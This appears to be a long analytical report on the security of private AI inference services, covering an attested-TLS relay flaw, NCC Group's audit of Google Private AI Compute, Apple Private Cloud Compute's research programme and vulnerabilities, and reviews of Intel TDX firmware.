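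According to Meta's white paper, the server creates a new key pair for every connection request, which also makes a relay harder. An attacker would have to extract the key during the handshake, before the phone timed out. Anyone who can do that to one of Meta's servers can probably read the messages in the same memory, so the relay would gain them little. An attacker who runs the genuine image on their own chip is more worrying, because they can prepare the extraction in advance. If they physically extract the chip's own signing key, they can also sign a report about any nonce, key or connection. To defend against that, controlling which chips the phone accepts matters more than the choice of report data.

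### The CVE and its conditions

The researchers first reported the flaw to a vendor on 7 October 2025, and the vendor acknowledged it on 14 December. They informed the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, on 11 January 2026. Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, publicly acknowledged the attacks on 27 February, and CVE-2026-33697 followed on 26 March.

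That CVE covers only Cocos AI. NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on AMD and Intel hardware, and records that no patch was available at publication. SC Media, summarising a story in The Register, obscured this by naming Meta's service as affected in the same sentence as the CVE. The researchers argue that the same flaw applies to Meta, but their timeline, which runs to September 2026, contains acknowledgements from Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems and Privasys, and none from Meta. Meta does not appear to have responded publicly.

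Sardar and colleagues write that attestation during the handshake fails "even without physical access". According to the CVE record, the attacker must first extract the server's temporary private key through physical access to the hardware, a side channel, or a transient execution attack, which exploits work that a processor does in advance and then discards. The two statements are compatible because some of these attacks need only software. The severity score of 7.5 in OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) is for a highly complex attack that requires local access to the machine and low privileges, so "without physical access" doesn't mean that a stranger could do it from anywhere on the internet.

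Sardar and colleagues point out that keys can also leak because a machine generated them badly. Some AMD Zen 5 processors had a flaw that could make them return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. The researchers add that this does not prove that any particular attested TLS product was vulnerable. The guest's software also generates the secrets for the key exchange, so an attacker who could predict the key might also be able to predict these secrets and decrypt the connection without relaying anything.

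They are less careful with scores. They compare their score of 7.5 with 5.9 for FABRICKED and 5.3 for AMD's memory-aliasing flaw, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. But a relay attacker often needs such a hardware flaw to obtain the key. Their list of later advisories, some rated critical, also includes faults that have little to do with when attestation happens. For example, ordinary code review could have found that Cocos AI could accept a report with empty report data, and that Edgeless Systems' policies failed to detect every substituted software image.

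### How much of confidential computing is affected

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replies that the research breaks one design pattern and leaves the hardware and remote attestation intact. This narrow claim is right, because the chips still sign true statements and the fault lies in how a client links a statement to a connection. The researchers themselves prefer attestation after the handshake, which depends on the same hardware.

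Van Lare is vice president of engineering at Anjuna, which sells an alternative. In Anjuna's pattern, a verifier attests each TEE and then releases a secret to it, which the two ends use to set up their connection. An impostor that never passed attestation doesn't have the secret. But the verifier still has to deliver the secret to the right machine. If it encrypts the secret with a public key named in the attestation report, an attacker who has stolen the matching private key can read the secret too. The pattern also suits connections between servers better than connections from a phone, which would need its own copy of the secret before it could connect anonymously.

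### The standards debate

The IETF's SEAT working group is deciding how attestation should work with TLS. According to SC Media, the group is building formal verification into its standards. One older proposal for attestation during the handshake was withdrawn on 23 July 2026, a day after the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body, archived its prototype.

Sardar describes three newer proposals. One attests after the handshake, and the other two attest both during and after it. Sardar argues that these two remain vulnerable and that attesting during the handshake adds complexity without security. Some members of the group have reproduced the results by putting the proposed report data into the published model. As of September, none of the three proposals had the "draft-ietf" name that the IETF gives to documents adopted by a working group. Sardar's paper about the attacks is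 also an individual submission, so its recommendation that developers "MUST urgently move" to attestation after the handshake is not an IETF position.

Sardar co-wrote the proposal for attestation after the handshake, and so has an interest in the outcome. Trail of Bits recommends the same scheme and has no evident stake in it. Privasys switched to attestation after the handshake on 4 September 2026. Meta's October white paper still describes the phone receiving a report inside the server's certificate, during the handshake.

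## Google Private AI Compute: an audit that leaves the operator trusted

WhatsApp's app checks a report signed by an AMD chip before it sends any messages. Google's Private AI Compute also uses AMD chips, but at its launch in November 2025, Google's own servers checked the reports and the phone relied on the result. The service runs Gemini models on data that phones have traditionally processed themselves, such as screen content, audio and end-to-end encrypted messages. Google promises in its technical brief, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), that nobody except the user can access this data, "including Google".

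Google hired NCC Group, which also reviewed WhatsApp's service, to examine the design. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) conclude that the design protects users well against rogue employees, but that Google as an organisation could still read users' data.

### From the phone to the TPU

The phone connects through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which hides the phone's network address from Google. The phone then opens an encrypted session with a frontend server using Google's open-source Oak Session protocol. The frontend passes the request to an orchestration pipeline, which chooses a machine to run the model. The answer returns through the pipeline to safety servers, which check it against Google's policies and look for copyrighted material.

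The frontend, the pipeline and the safety servers run in confidential virtual machines (CVMs). The model runs on tensor processing units (TPUs), accelerators that Google designs. Google describes its "hardened TPU platform" as comparable to a typical trusted execution environment (TEE), partly because nobody can open a command shell on it.

### Who checks the attestation

Two internal Google systems control whether a frontend server may read a user's data. Borg Prime coordinates every task on Google's network, and Keystore holds cryptographic keys and uses them for other programs. Anderson and colleagues describe the following chain.

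1. A frontend server starts in a CVM and sends its attestation report to Borg Prime.
2. Borg Prime checks the report and gives the server a signed token that expires after a limited time.
3. The phone encrypts its session so that only the holder of a particular private key can read it. The matching public key came with the phone's software.
4. Keystore holds that private key. The frontend presents its token, and Keystore does the decryption for it.

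The phone therefore verifies only that the server can use the right key. It does not receive the measurement or the patch level, so it could not reject a server with old firmware, whereas WhatsApp's app now does. Google's brief calls this step "mutual attestation", but the server proves only that it controls a key that Google grants.

The servers behind the frontend identify themselves to each other in a similar way. Each one creates a key pair when it starts, and Borg Prime signs a token for the public key. Because the tokens expire, the servers also depend on Google's internal time service.

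### A hundred person-days

Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the audit between April and the report's publication in November 2025. They spent 21 days reviewing the architecture and 20 examining the Oak Session library and the encryption between the frontend and the model servers. Another 44 days covered the relay, the frontend's source code, the transparency log, crash records and the rules for outgoing data. They used the remaining 15 to write and review the public report.

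The scope excluded the AMD SEV-SNP platform and the phone apps, so the consultants assumed the CVMs' isolation was sound and didn't check whether the apps verify the server's key correctly. In WhatsApp's system, several of the worst flaws were in the app's checks.

According to Anderson and colleagues, user data can escape only if Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware allows it. They considered all three in the architecture review, but none is on the list of components for detailed review. The audit therefore gives much better evidence about the frontend's code than about the systems that decide which frontend to trust.

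The consultants also relied on Google for some of their evidence. They lacked permission to open Google's deployment tools, so Google crashed three programs over a screen share and showed that none saved a copy of its memory. The consultants could not confirm that user data never reached any other program. They reviewed more than 370 connections to other Google services only lightly, and some documentation links were broken. They nevertheless state in one chapter that they fully covered all its components.

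### Timing, memory and an incomplete transcript

The audit produced 11 findings, of which three were medium severity, four low and four informational. The most important finding for privacy involves the relay. Before a session, the phone gets an anonymous token from an issuing server, much as WhatsApp's app does. As with WhatsApp, an insider who compares the times recorded on the issuing and inference servers may be able to link a device to its request. Each of the four steps in the handshake narrows the possible matches.

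Suppose that other people's requests arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second, and that the handshake narrows the target's request to a window of w seconds. The chance that nobody else's request falls in that window is

e^(−λw).

With a two-second window, this chance is 82% if one other request arrives every ten seconds on average, but only about 0.005% if five arrive every second. Google relies on this effect in its reply, calling the risk theoretical and arguing that the number of users adds enough noise to hide any one of them.

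That answer is convincing for an ordinary request at a busy time, but less so for people with unusual habits, such as regularly uploading long documents or always sending two requests together. Anderson and colleagues rate the finding medium overall, with low exploitability, but they call timing the most prominent privacy risk because a lone insider might try a timing attack with little chance of being caught. They understood that Google was developing a mitigation, though Google's published reply does not describe one.

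Several of the flaws would let an attacker disrupt the service without reading any data. The Oak Session library set no limit on the number of queued messages, or on the amount of attestation data a client could send before the handshake. An attacker could use either flaw to exhaust a server's memory. The table of findings rates both as medium, but the executive summary describes the denial-of-service risk as low. Google said it was fixing both flaws. A malicious app could also use up a phone's certificate quota, causing Google to block the phone's owner as an abuser.

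The "Lack of Full Protocol Transcript" finding is harder to judge. In a well-designed handshake, both sides normally verify a record of every message to detect tampering, but the Oak Session library did not record the complete exchange. The consultants rated the risk low, although they could not determine whether it was exploitable, and Google was still designing a fix. The low rating should be treated as provisional because, in attested TLS, small differences in what an attestation report covered determined which relay attacks worked.

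The consultants also noticed a fragile function in the same library. It checks that each successful attestation belongs to the current session, but it reports success even when there are none. A session without successful attestations should not reach this check in normal use, so they recorded the problem as an observation rather than a finding. They recommended making the function fail in that case.

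### Why NCC Group considers the trust unavoidable

Anderson and colleagues write that Google has robustly limited the risk to user data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". They argue that a chip has to work on readable data to run a large model, so whoever designs the chip could add a hidden channel that copies the data out.

The consultants consider avoiding this with homomorphic encryption or with multi-party computation, which would split the work among several companies so that none of them saw the data unless enough of them colluded. Both can handle simple tasks, such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation, so users have to trust the maker of the accelerator, which here is Google. The consultants argue that since Google has this power anyway, a design centred on Borg Prime fits the situation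 well and benefits from Google's existing security procedures. They know of no commercially reasonable protection that Google has left out.

### The case against accepting it

The argument about chips is sound, but it doesn't justify the role of Borg Prime. To add a hidden channel to a TPU, Google would have to change the design, manufacture the chips and install them, and the evidence would remain in the silicon. Anderson and colleagues describe a much easier method, in which Borg Prime issues a fraudulent token to a modified frontend that sends a copy of the data elsewhere. This requires no new hardware, and the phone would not detect it. If the phone checked AMD's report against a public list of approved software, Google could no longer use this method, or at least not secretly, though it could still alter the chips.

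The phrase "as a whole organization" is also stronger than the evidence supports. According to the audit, Google's procedures stop a single insider from compromising Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware, but a few senior engineers working together might still be able to, and a court could order Google to cooperate. Google claims to protect against "any single or coordinated insider access", but the public report gives no detailed test of the procedures that claim depends on.

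Other services divide these roles among several companies. The writing app solstone, for example, sends work to rented machines in Microsoft's cloud. According to the vendor's own description, *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), the app checks AMD's and NVIDIA's signatures locally, on the user's device, and sends nothing if a check fails. The service is far smaller than Google's.

| Service | Maker of the main processor | Maker of the accelerator | Who checks the frontend's attestation |
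|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp Private Processing | AMD | NVIDIA | The user's phone |
| solstone | AMD | NVIDIA | The user's device |
| Private AI Compute at launch | AMD | Google | Google |

Google has also separated the roles in other products. NCC Group's *Public Report* on Confidential Space, a Google Cloud product which the firm assessed the same spring, describes support for an independent attestation service run by Intel. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a version of its private AI service that runs in Google's cloud on Intel processors and NVIDIA accelerators. Google Cloud says that it and Apple built open-source host software for this version so that outsiders can inspect the system. These examples make it hard to argue that one company has to be the chip designer, the operator and the verifier.

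Dividing the roles still requires trust. A phone that checks a signature from AMD, Intel or NVIDIA relies on that company to design its chips honestly and protect its signing keys. But an operator that uses another company's chips can forge a report only with that company's help or by exploiting a flaw in its hardware, while Google needs neither to forge one for its own TPUs.

Google's newer hardware only partly changes this. In November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx (Vahdat 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* calls it Google's first confidential TPU and reports that it uses AMD host processors. AMD can vouch for the host, but Google still designs the accelerator that does the arithmetic.

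### Public summaries of private reports

NCC Group gave Google a private report on each of the two stages of detailed review, and the 26-page public document condenses each report into a chapter. Most findings get a few sentences, and some appear only as a title and a rating. An outside expert therefore can't reconstruct the consultants' reasoning about, for example, the incomplete transcript. The WhatsApp reports have enough detail for readers to follow individual attacks and judge the repairs.

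The table of findings marks all 11 as "Reported". Google told the consultants that it was fixing some of them, and in a few places the report repeats Google's account of what it had done, but it records no retest of any finding. The report therefore doesn't show which flaws remained when the service launched.

Google also published cryptographic hashes of the service's programs in a public ledger, but Anderson and colleagues found that only Google and auditors it gave internal access could verify that the system was sound. The instructions for auditors did not explain how to recognise Google's genuine signing keys, so a program signed with an attacker's key could have passed. It was also unclear whether the ledger covered every configuration file that affected security. An omission of this kind let an insider load code into WhatsApp's CVMs.

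### What Google has delivered since

In November 2025, Google said that future releases would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence from both the phone and the server. It also promised more third-party audits, easier inspection of code and programs, and an extension of its bug bounty scheme to Private AI Compute.

Google has commissioned at least one more audit. The page for an unrelated review, Trail of Bits' *Google Longfellow* (2025), links to the firm's September 2026 audit of "Secure Server-Side Memory" for Private AI Compute. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced that feature the same month.

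Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, reports that Google has also published an updated technical brief and what it describes as a tamper-proof record of its server software. Phones "will be able to" verify the software before they send personal data. If they do this by checking AMD's signature and comparing the measurement with the public record, Google will have answered the main objection to its original design. If they still rely on a token from Borg Prime, the record will help only people who can independently verify what the servers are running. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes the stronger arrangement, in which the client checks the attestation and public logs let auditors later determine what ran on a given day.

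The bounty is the least certain of the promises. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports more than $17 million in rewards across the company's programmes, and Google has invited privacy experts to review Private AI Compute's architecture. Neither fact shows whether researchers can claim a reward for finding a flaw in it.

The planned memory feature makes the remaining trust in Google more important. The original service discarded a user's data at the end of each session, so a fraudulent frontend could capture only the requests that passed through it. Google now plans to store encrypted context between sessions, with the keys held only on the user's devices. According to Pogorelec, a protected server will temporarily decrypt the data when the model needs it. An attacker who stole the stored files would therefore gain little, but a fraudulent server that a phone accepted as genuine could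 read the context built up over many earlier sessions.

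## Apple Private Cloud Compute: inspection open to outside researchers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The user's device checks the servers and sends a request only to those that prove they are running software listed in a public log. Google kept this check on its own servers at launch. Apple also publishes the PCC software, so outsiders can examine it and earn a reward for finding a flaw.

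*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) found that PCC also handled some routine tasks, such as summarising an email. The device sent these requests to Apple's servers automatically, without telling the user, and no setting kept all requests on the device.

### Five requirements

Apple's June 2024 design overview, *Private Cloud Compute*, sets five requirements. Servers may use personal data only to answer the request and must keep none of it afterwards ("stateless computation"). Technical measures must enforce the privacy promises without relying on outside equipment such as load balancers ("enforceable guarantees"). Apple's staff must have no special access that bypasses the protections, even during an outage ("no privileged runtime access"). An attacker must not be able to target one user without attacking the whole system ("non-targetability").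 Researchers must be able to check these promises and confirm that the software they inspected is the software in use ("verifiable transparency").

Apple built the servers, which it calls nodes, from its own chips and a reduced version of its iPhone and Mac operating systems. It left out remote shells, debugging tools and general-purpose logging. A node can send out log entries and metrics only in formats that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance. Whenever a node restarts, its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, generates a new random key for the data disk and discards the old one, which makes everything previously written to the disk unreadable. Between restarts, privacy depends on the software deleting each request after answering it.

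The device encrypts each request so that only nodes with a valid certificate and a logged measurement can decrypt it. The load balancer gives each device only a few nodes to choose from, so a single compromised node could decrypt only a small share of requests.

### How an outsider can inspect a release

Apple opened its research tools to everyone in October 2024. The main one, the Virtual Research Environment, runs a node's software in a virtual machine on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 GB of memory. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists what a researcher can do with these tools.

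1. List the releases in the transparency log and verify that the log is consistent.
2. Download the programs for one release and compare their measurements with the log entry.
3. Start the release in the virtual machine, send prompts to a demonstration model, and use a debugger to follow what the software does with them. The researcher can also modify the software.
4. Read the source code of certain components, including the programs that create and check attestations and the filter for outgoing log entries.
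5. Send Apple a report with evidence of what an attacker could do.

Apple gives outside researchers much more to work with than the hashes that Google published at launch. But Apple adapted the kernel and startup process for the virtual machine and replaced the Secure Enclave with a virtual one, so a flaw in the real hardware may not appear there.

### What Apple pays

Apple announced these maximum rewards for PCC in October 2024.

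| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Remote attack that runs any code with any permissions | $1,000,000 |
| Remote attack that obtains a user's request data, or sensitive information about it, outside the protected system | $250,000 |
| The same kind of access from a privileged network position | $150,000 |
| Running code that the attestation does not cover | $100,000 |
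| Accidental disclosure caused by a deployment or configuration error | $50,000 |

Apple revised its bounty programme in November 2025 and still offers $1,000,000 for the most serious attack on PCC. A payment of $150,000 in 2026 matches the third row. Apple announced that the same revision doubled the top reward for a remote attack on an Apple device that requires no action by the user, from $1 million to $2 million. Apple's guidelines also exclude PCC from the bonuses for flaws in beta software and in Lockdown Mode, a high-security setting. Apple had described the original PCC rewards as comparable to those for the iPhone, but a researcher able to attack either now has a financial reason to choose the iPhone.

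### A flaw in the startup program

Apple paid $150,000 to Drinor Selmanaj, founder and chief technology officer of the security company Sentry, for finding a vulnerability in Private Cloud Compute (Amir, 2026, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*). He found it through the Virtual Research Environment.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) traces the flaw to darwin-init, the first ordinary program to run when a node starts. This program has full administrator rights and downloads, unpacks and installs the node's other software. For some archive formats, it failed to check the file names inside the archive. A file name can include a path to another folder, so a malicious archive could put files where they did not belong, and the files would still be there when the main service started. Selmanaj used this to redirect the node's telemetry, including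 data about its AI work, to his own server.

Two checks could have stopped the attack. The published source code contained a function to validate the configuration of these software packages, but the function was empty. The configuration could also list a hash for each package, but the hash was optional, so an attacker who supplied the configuration could leave it out. WhatsApp's configuration file had created a similar weakness.

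An attacker would need some control over what the node received as it started. Apple's description, in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), says "an attacker in a privileged network position" may be able to leak sensitive information. Apple fixed the flaw in PCC release 5E290.3, and the CVE record appeared in May 2026. GCVE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) lists a medium severity score of 6.5, based on a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity. The integrity rating is hard to reconcile with an attack that writes files as an administrator.

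The bounty scheme worked as Apple intended, since an outsider found the flaw and Apple repaired it. But Apple logs every production release, so users' devices would have accepted the releases with this flaw as genuine.

### Live servers that differed from the source code

Dittmar and colleagues tested the live service. To use PCC, a device first obtains a long-lived token showing that it is eligible. It then anonymously exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens and uses them to make requests. The researchers altered the tokens on their own devices and recorded what Apple's servers accepted.

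| What Apple's design or source code specifies | What the servers did |
|---|---|
| A one-time token is valid for a single request | Accepted the same token two to five times |
| The server checks that the one-time token came from the long-lived token | Accepted a pair from two different devices |
| The node verifies the signature on the long-lived token | Accepted a token whose signature was all zeros |

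These gaps mainly weaken Apple's defences against overuse. They don't let a stranger read anyone's requests, and an attacker would still need a valid one-time token. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

The third row matters most for public inspection. The published source includes the signature check, but Apple had apparently not switched it on. Someone who read only the source would have assumed it was active.

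The researchers also found that each one-time token comes with a random value that can link it to the long-lived token. Anyone with all three could tell which requests came from the same device. Apple limits this risk by giving all three only to the node that processes the request, so the protection fails if that node is compromised.

In another test, the model's answers did not depend on earlier requests. This is consistent with Apple's promise to keep no data, but a server could store a prompt without using it in later answers.

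### What the published programs leave uncertain

Apple publishes all the programs but only part of the source code. Like Meta with WhatsApp's images, it does not offer reproducible builds. The programs also lack symbols (the names that programmers give to functions), which slows reverse-engineering. Apple does not release the production models, so researchers can run only demonstration models in the virtual machine.

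Another weakness is that devices may send data to software before any outsider has had a chance to examine it. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the related software updates are available. Publication can expose a malicious release, which should deter Apple from making one, but it may come too late to protect the first users.

*The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) examines whether a logged program could secretly keep users' data. Its example is Apple Reference Image, a feature announced in September 2026 that certifies that a photo came from a real iPhone camera. PCC has to process the unencrypted sensor data to produce the certified photo.

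The researchers built a small simulation with two servers, both on the approved list. The servers returned identical files for all 27 test photos and passed the same checks, but one of them also calculated and stored a gradient, the set of numbers that a training program uses to adjust a model. For one image and a simple type of network, the gradient for a neuron's weights equals the gradient for its bias (a constant added to the neuron's input) multiplied by the image:

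∇W = ∇b × x, so x = ∇W ÷ ∇b.

If a pixel has the value 0.6 and the bias gradient is 0.2, the server stores 0.12, and dividing by 0.2 recovers the pixel's value. The stored gradient took up about 48 KB per photo and was enough to reconstruct a 64 × 64 pixel version almost exactly. A company could therefore delete every photo and still hold recognisable copies in what looks like training data.

Husain and Nguyen did not test Apple's software, and they don't claim that Apple trains on these photos. Their simulation also leaves out two obstacles the operator would face in PCC. The code that computed the gradient would be in a published program, where researchers could find it, and the operator would have to get the result off the node before a restart erased it. Husain and Nguyen recommend blocking persistent storage and outgoing connections unless the task needs them, and having independent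 reviewers check those permissions.

### Checking the hardware

A researcher with a Mac can't inspect a server in Apple's data centre. This is a serious limitation for the original nodes because Apple both designs the chip and runs the server, as Google does with its TPUs. If Apple certified a modified machine, the phone could not detect that the machine's reported measurement was false.

Apple controls which servers receive certificates. During manufacturing, it takes high-resolution images of each server's components, seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Apple checks the server again when it reaches the data centre. Several Apple teams compare records from independent sources, and the process is monitored by an outside observer who is not named in Apple's design overview.

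The accounting firm Ernst & Young has examined this process. In a SOC 3 report, the public version of a control report, Apple (2026) describes a signing ceremony that needs members of three separate teams and may cover thousands of nodes. A software toolkit runs five checks on each node, and any failure blocks the certificate. The ceremony also includes controls to confirm that the offline signing devices have not issued certificates at any other time, which is the evidence an outsider would most want. Ernst & Young concluded that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. Apple has published these reports quarterly, starting with the one covering the year to July 2025.

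The firm did not assess physical security at the three companies that host some of the nodes, and it gave no opinion on Apple's AI services. The report is meant only for Apple, members of its security research device programme and its business customers. Anyone else who reads it must agree not to rely on it.

### The move to Google's data centres

Apple announced the Google Cloud version of PCC in June 2026. Its servers, which use Intel's TDX and NVIDIA GPUs, handle the most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and tool use. Apple also built its new models using the technology behind Google's Gemini models. The original nodes remain in service. iClarified's *Leaked Images Show Alleged Apple M5 Server for Private Cloud Compute* (2026) describes unconfirmed pictures of a newer version with up to 32 computing boards.

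The Google arrangement makes users less dependent on Apple's own hardware certificates. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so one company acting alone should not be able to forge it. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in use, and it still decides which software its devices will trust.

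The disadvantage is a larger trusted computing base. An essay on the blog Unmitigated Risk praises PCC for replacing promises with evidence, but lists many attacks on the technologies that the Google version uses. In one of them, TDXRay, researchers reconstructed users' prompts word for word from a TDX virtual machine by monitoring how its tokenizer used the processor's cache. The WhatsApp auditors had warned of a similar leak on AMD chips but had not tried to exploit it.

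Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone to stop such attacks. It also applies its inspection and access rules to the host software outside the virtual machine. To watch the cache, an attacker would first have to get code onto a host that is supposed to run only approved programs. This is a sensible defence against a Google administrator, but it assumes that the host software has no exploitable flaw.

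Apple said the Google servers would gain the full set of protections gradually during a preview that summer. It promised to publish the programs they run and to give researchers in the bounty programme access to live nodes in a research mode. Researchers could then run tests on real hardware, which the virtual machine does not allow. The latest Ernst & Young report does not cover the Google servers, because its reporting period ended before the announcement and it describes only nodes with Apple chips.

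### Why few public findings prove little

Selmanaj's flaw and the token discrepancies are the main published weaknesses from the first two years of open research. This short list is reassuring only if many capable people searched thoroughly, and the public record does not show how many did.

Suppose a flaw exists and each researcher who examines the relevant code has a 5% chance of finding it. If they work independently, the chance that all n miss it is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 86% for three researchers and about 8% for 50. Finding no flaw is therefore weak evidence that no such flaw exists if three researchers have looked, but fairly strong evidence if 50 have.

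The WhatsApp audits are also a reason for caution, because two paid teams found 42 distinct problems in a comparable service within a few months. Apple's design may well be better, and Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) called it "exceptional" when Apple announced it, but a well-designed system can still contain an empty validation function. Some researchers may also have found flaws that they reported privately, sold or kept to themselves.

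### Public inspection compared with a contracted audit

When nobody finds anything, a bounty costs Apple little beyond the expense of maintaining the research tools, and researchers go unpaid for months of work. A company that hires auditors pays for their time whatever they find, but it knows how much effort went into the search. Readers can use a figure like Trail of Bits' twelve engineer-weeks at WhatsApp to judge how much a clean result means, but the bounty programme provides no such figure.

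Trail of Bits also had better access, since it could examine all of Meta's source code and its deployed machines. PCC researchers have a virtual machine and part of the source code, and the live service limits how much they can test. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple blocked a token for the rest of the day after about 1,000 requests, and that heavy use could disable one for a month or two. But public researchers can examine every new release, whereas an audit covers one version. They can also choose their own targets instead of working within a scope set by the client.

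Auditors and bounty hunters also have different incentives. An auditor depends on the client for the contract and perhaps for permission to publish, but has to examine every component in scope, including the dull ones. A bounty hunter has no such duty and tends to look where a reward seems likely. Apple bases its payments partly on proof of what an attacker could exploit, so a researcher who reports an incomplete defence may earn nothing without showing how to attack it. An auditor assigned to darwin-init could have reported the empty validation function as soon as they read it, while Selmanaj built a working exploit around it.

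## Intel TDX: three reviews of the same firmware

The auditors of WhatsApp's and Google's private AI services assumed that the isolation in AMD's chips worked. Apple's newest servers rely on Intel's equivalent, TDX, which Google and Microsoft also offer to their cloud customers. Google has reviewed the TDX firmware twice and Microsoft once, all with Intel's cooperation. In its second review, published in February 2026, Google found a flaw that let a hostile hypervisor take over a protected machine. The flaw was in live migration, a feature Microsoft had reported on 18 months earlier.

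Google and Microsoft are unusual reviewers because TDX treats cloud operators like them as potential attackers. They know what an operator can do to a server, but they also have a commercial interest in telling customers that TDX is safe.

### What the firmware does

On a TDX server, the hypervisor must call the TDX module to create each trust domain (Intel's name for a confidential virtual machine), give it memory and run it. Intel writes and signs the module, which runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor can't enter. In *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review*, Aktas, Cohen and colleagues (2023) describe the module as essentially a second hypervisor between the host's hypervisor and the guest. They consider bugs in such complex software inevitable, so customers need attestation to check which version is running.

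Three other Intel programs prepare the server before the TDX module runs. MCHECK verifies that the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, has configured the hardware safely. A loader then installs a second loader, which checks Intel's signature on the module and installs the module. A serious flaw in any of these programs could compromise the module's security.

The threat model assumes that an attacker may control the BIOS, the hypervisor, the host's operating system and neighbouring virtual machines. Intel promises to keep a trust domain's data confidential and unaltered. It doesn't promise availability, because an operator can always switch the server off. Google's second review found several ways for a hypervisor to shut down the module, and Intel classed none of them as a vulnerability.

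Intel treats a crash differently when a customer can cause it. Microsoft's review found that any program in an ordinary virtual machine could use a new TDX instruction to make some hypervisors shut that virtual machine down. If several customers had software in the same virtual machine, one of them could stop the others' work. This flaw received a CVE number and a severity score of 6.5 out of ten.

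### Moving a running machine

Cloud operators move running virtual machines between servers to repair hardware or balance the load. An ordinary hypervisor does this by copying the virtual machine's memory, but a TDX hypervisor can't read that memory, so TDX 1.5 added a protected form of live migration.

1. Each server runs a small helper called a migration TD, which is itself a trust domain. The two helpers check each other's attestation and exchange encryption keys.
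2. The module on the first server encrypts the customer's settings and memory. The hypervisor carries this data to the second server without being able to read it.
3. The second hypervisor creates an empty trust domain, and the module there decrypts the data into it. Meanwhile, the customer's machine can keep running on the first server.
4. The first module pauses the machine while the remaining processor state moves across. The copy on the second server then starts, sometimes before all of its memory has arrived.

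The module must ensure that only one copy runs at a time. A malicious migration TD could give the keys to the hypervisor, so the customer's attestation report includes a hash that identifies the migration TD.

### Three reviews compared

*Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) describes Microsoft's review. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's second review.

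| | Google, April 2023 | Microsoft, August 2024 | Google, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 1.0, before release | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Duration | 9 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Lesser items | 5 | 15 | 35 |
| Highest severity score | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| How the team ran the firmware | No test machine | Emulator | TDX server |

The duration and the 35 lesser items in the last column come from Intel's account of the work, *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026). Google's report describes 11 of these items in detail.

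For the first review, Google's engineers examined 81 possible lines of attack by reading source code and design documents. They used Frama-C, which analyses code without running it, and weggli, which searches code for risky patterns. The most serious flaw was in the first loader, which restored the host's table of instructions for handling interrupts just before leaving its privileged mode. An interrupt in that brief interval could run the attacker's code with the loader's privileges. Intel fixed all ten flaws before TDX went on sale, so none received a CVE number.

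Microsoft's team considered 29 lines of attack and finished with a two-week session alongside Intel's staff. It built an emulator called Cornelius, which runs the module and the second loader as a virtual machine on Windows. Cornelius can save and restore the machine's state, which makes fuzzing much faster, and it can stop when the firmware makes a memory error. Microsoft has since open-sourced it.

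For the third review, Google had a real TDX server. Its engineers wrote TDXplore, a set of Python scripts that send individual commands to the module in any order. They also used the static analysis tools Frama-C and CodeQL, but these found little. Frama-C's memory warnings were all false alarms because it handled some of the module's data structures incorrectly.

The counts in the table don't show whether TDX became safer, because the first team reviewed unfinished software, the later teams reviewed released versions with new features, and Intel's classification affects the totals. In 2025, Google found two similar errors in the code that reads migrated settings. In the first, the module tracked the number of unread bytes in a 32-bit counter that could not hold a negative number. If the module subtracted eight when the counter was at zero, the counter became 4,294,967,288, and the module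 kept reading past the end of the data. Other limits stopped it after 512 fields of 16 bytes, or 8,192 bytes. The leaked data included values that would help an attacker exploit other flaws.

Intel gave that error a CVE number and a score of 4.4. The second error also leaked such values, but Intel did not class it as a vulnerability because it exposed a more limited area of memory.

### What all three left out

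None of the three teams reviewed the code of MCHECK, which Intel delivers in encrypted form. Aktas and colleagues had to accept Intel's word for many of MCHECK's checks, including one that stops the BIOS from giving two addresses to the same piece of memory, and they urged Intel to publish the source. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists serious flaws in MCHECK that Intel addressed in May and August 2025.

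The same guidance lists flaws in ACTM, a module that checks the memory configuration. Aktas and colleagues had warned that ACTM and several other Intel modules run with the same privileges as the first TDX loader. A flaw in one of them could therefore compromise TDX even if the TDX code had no flaws.

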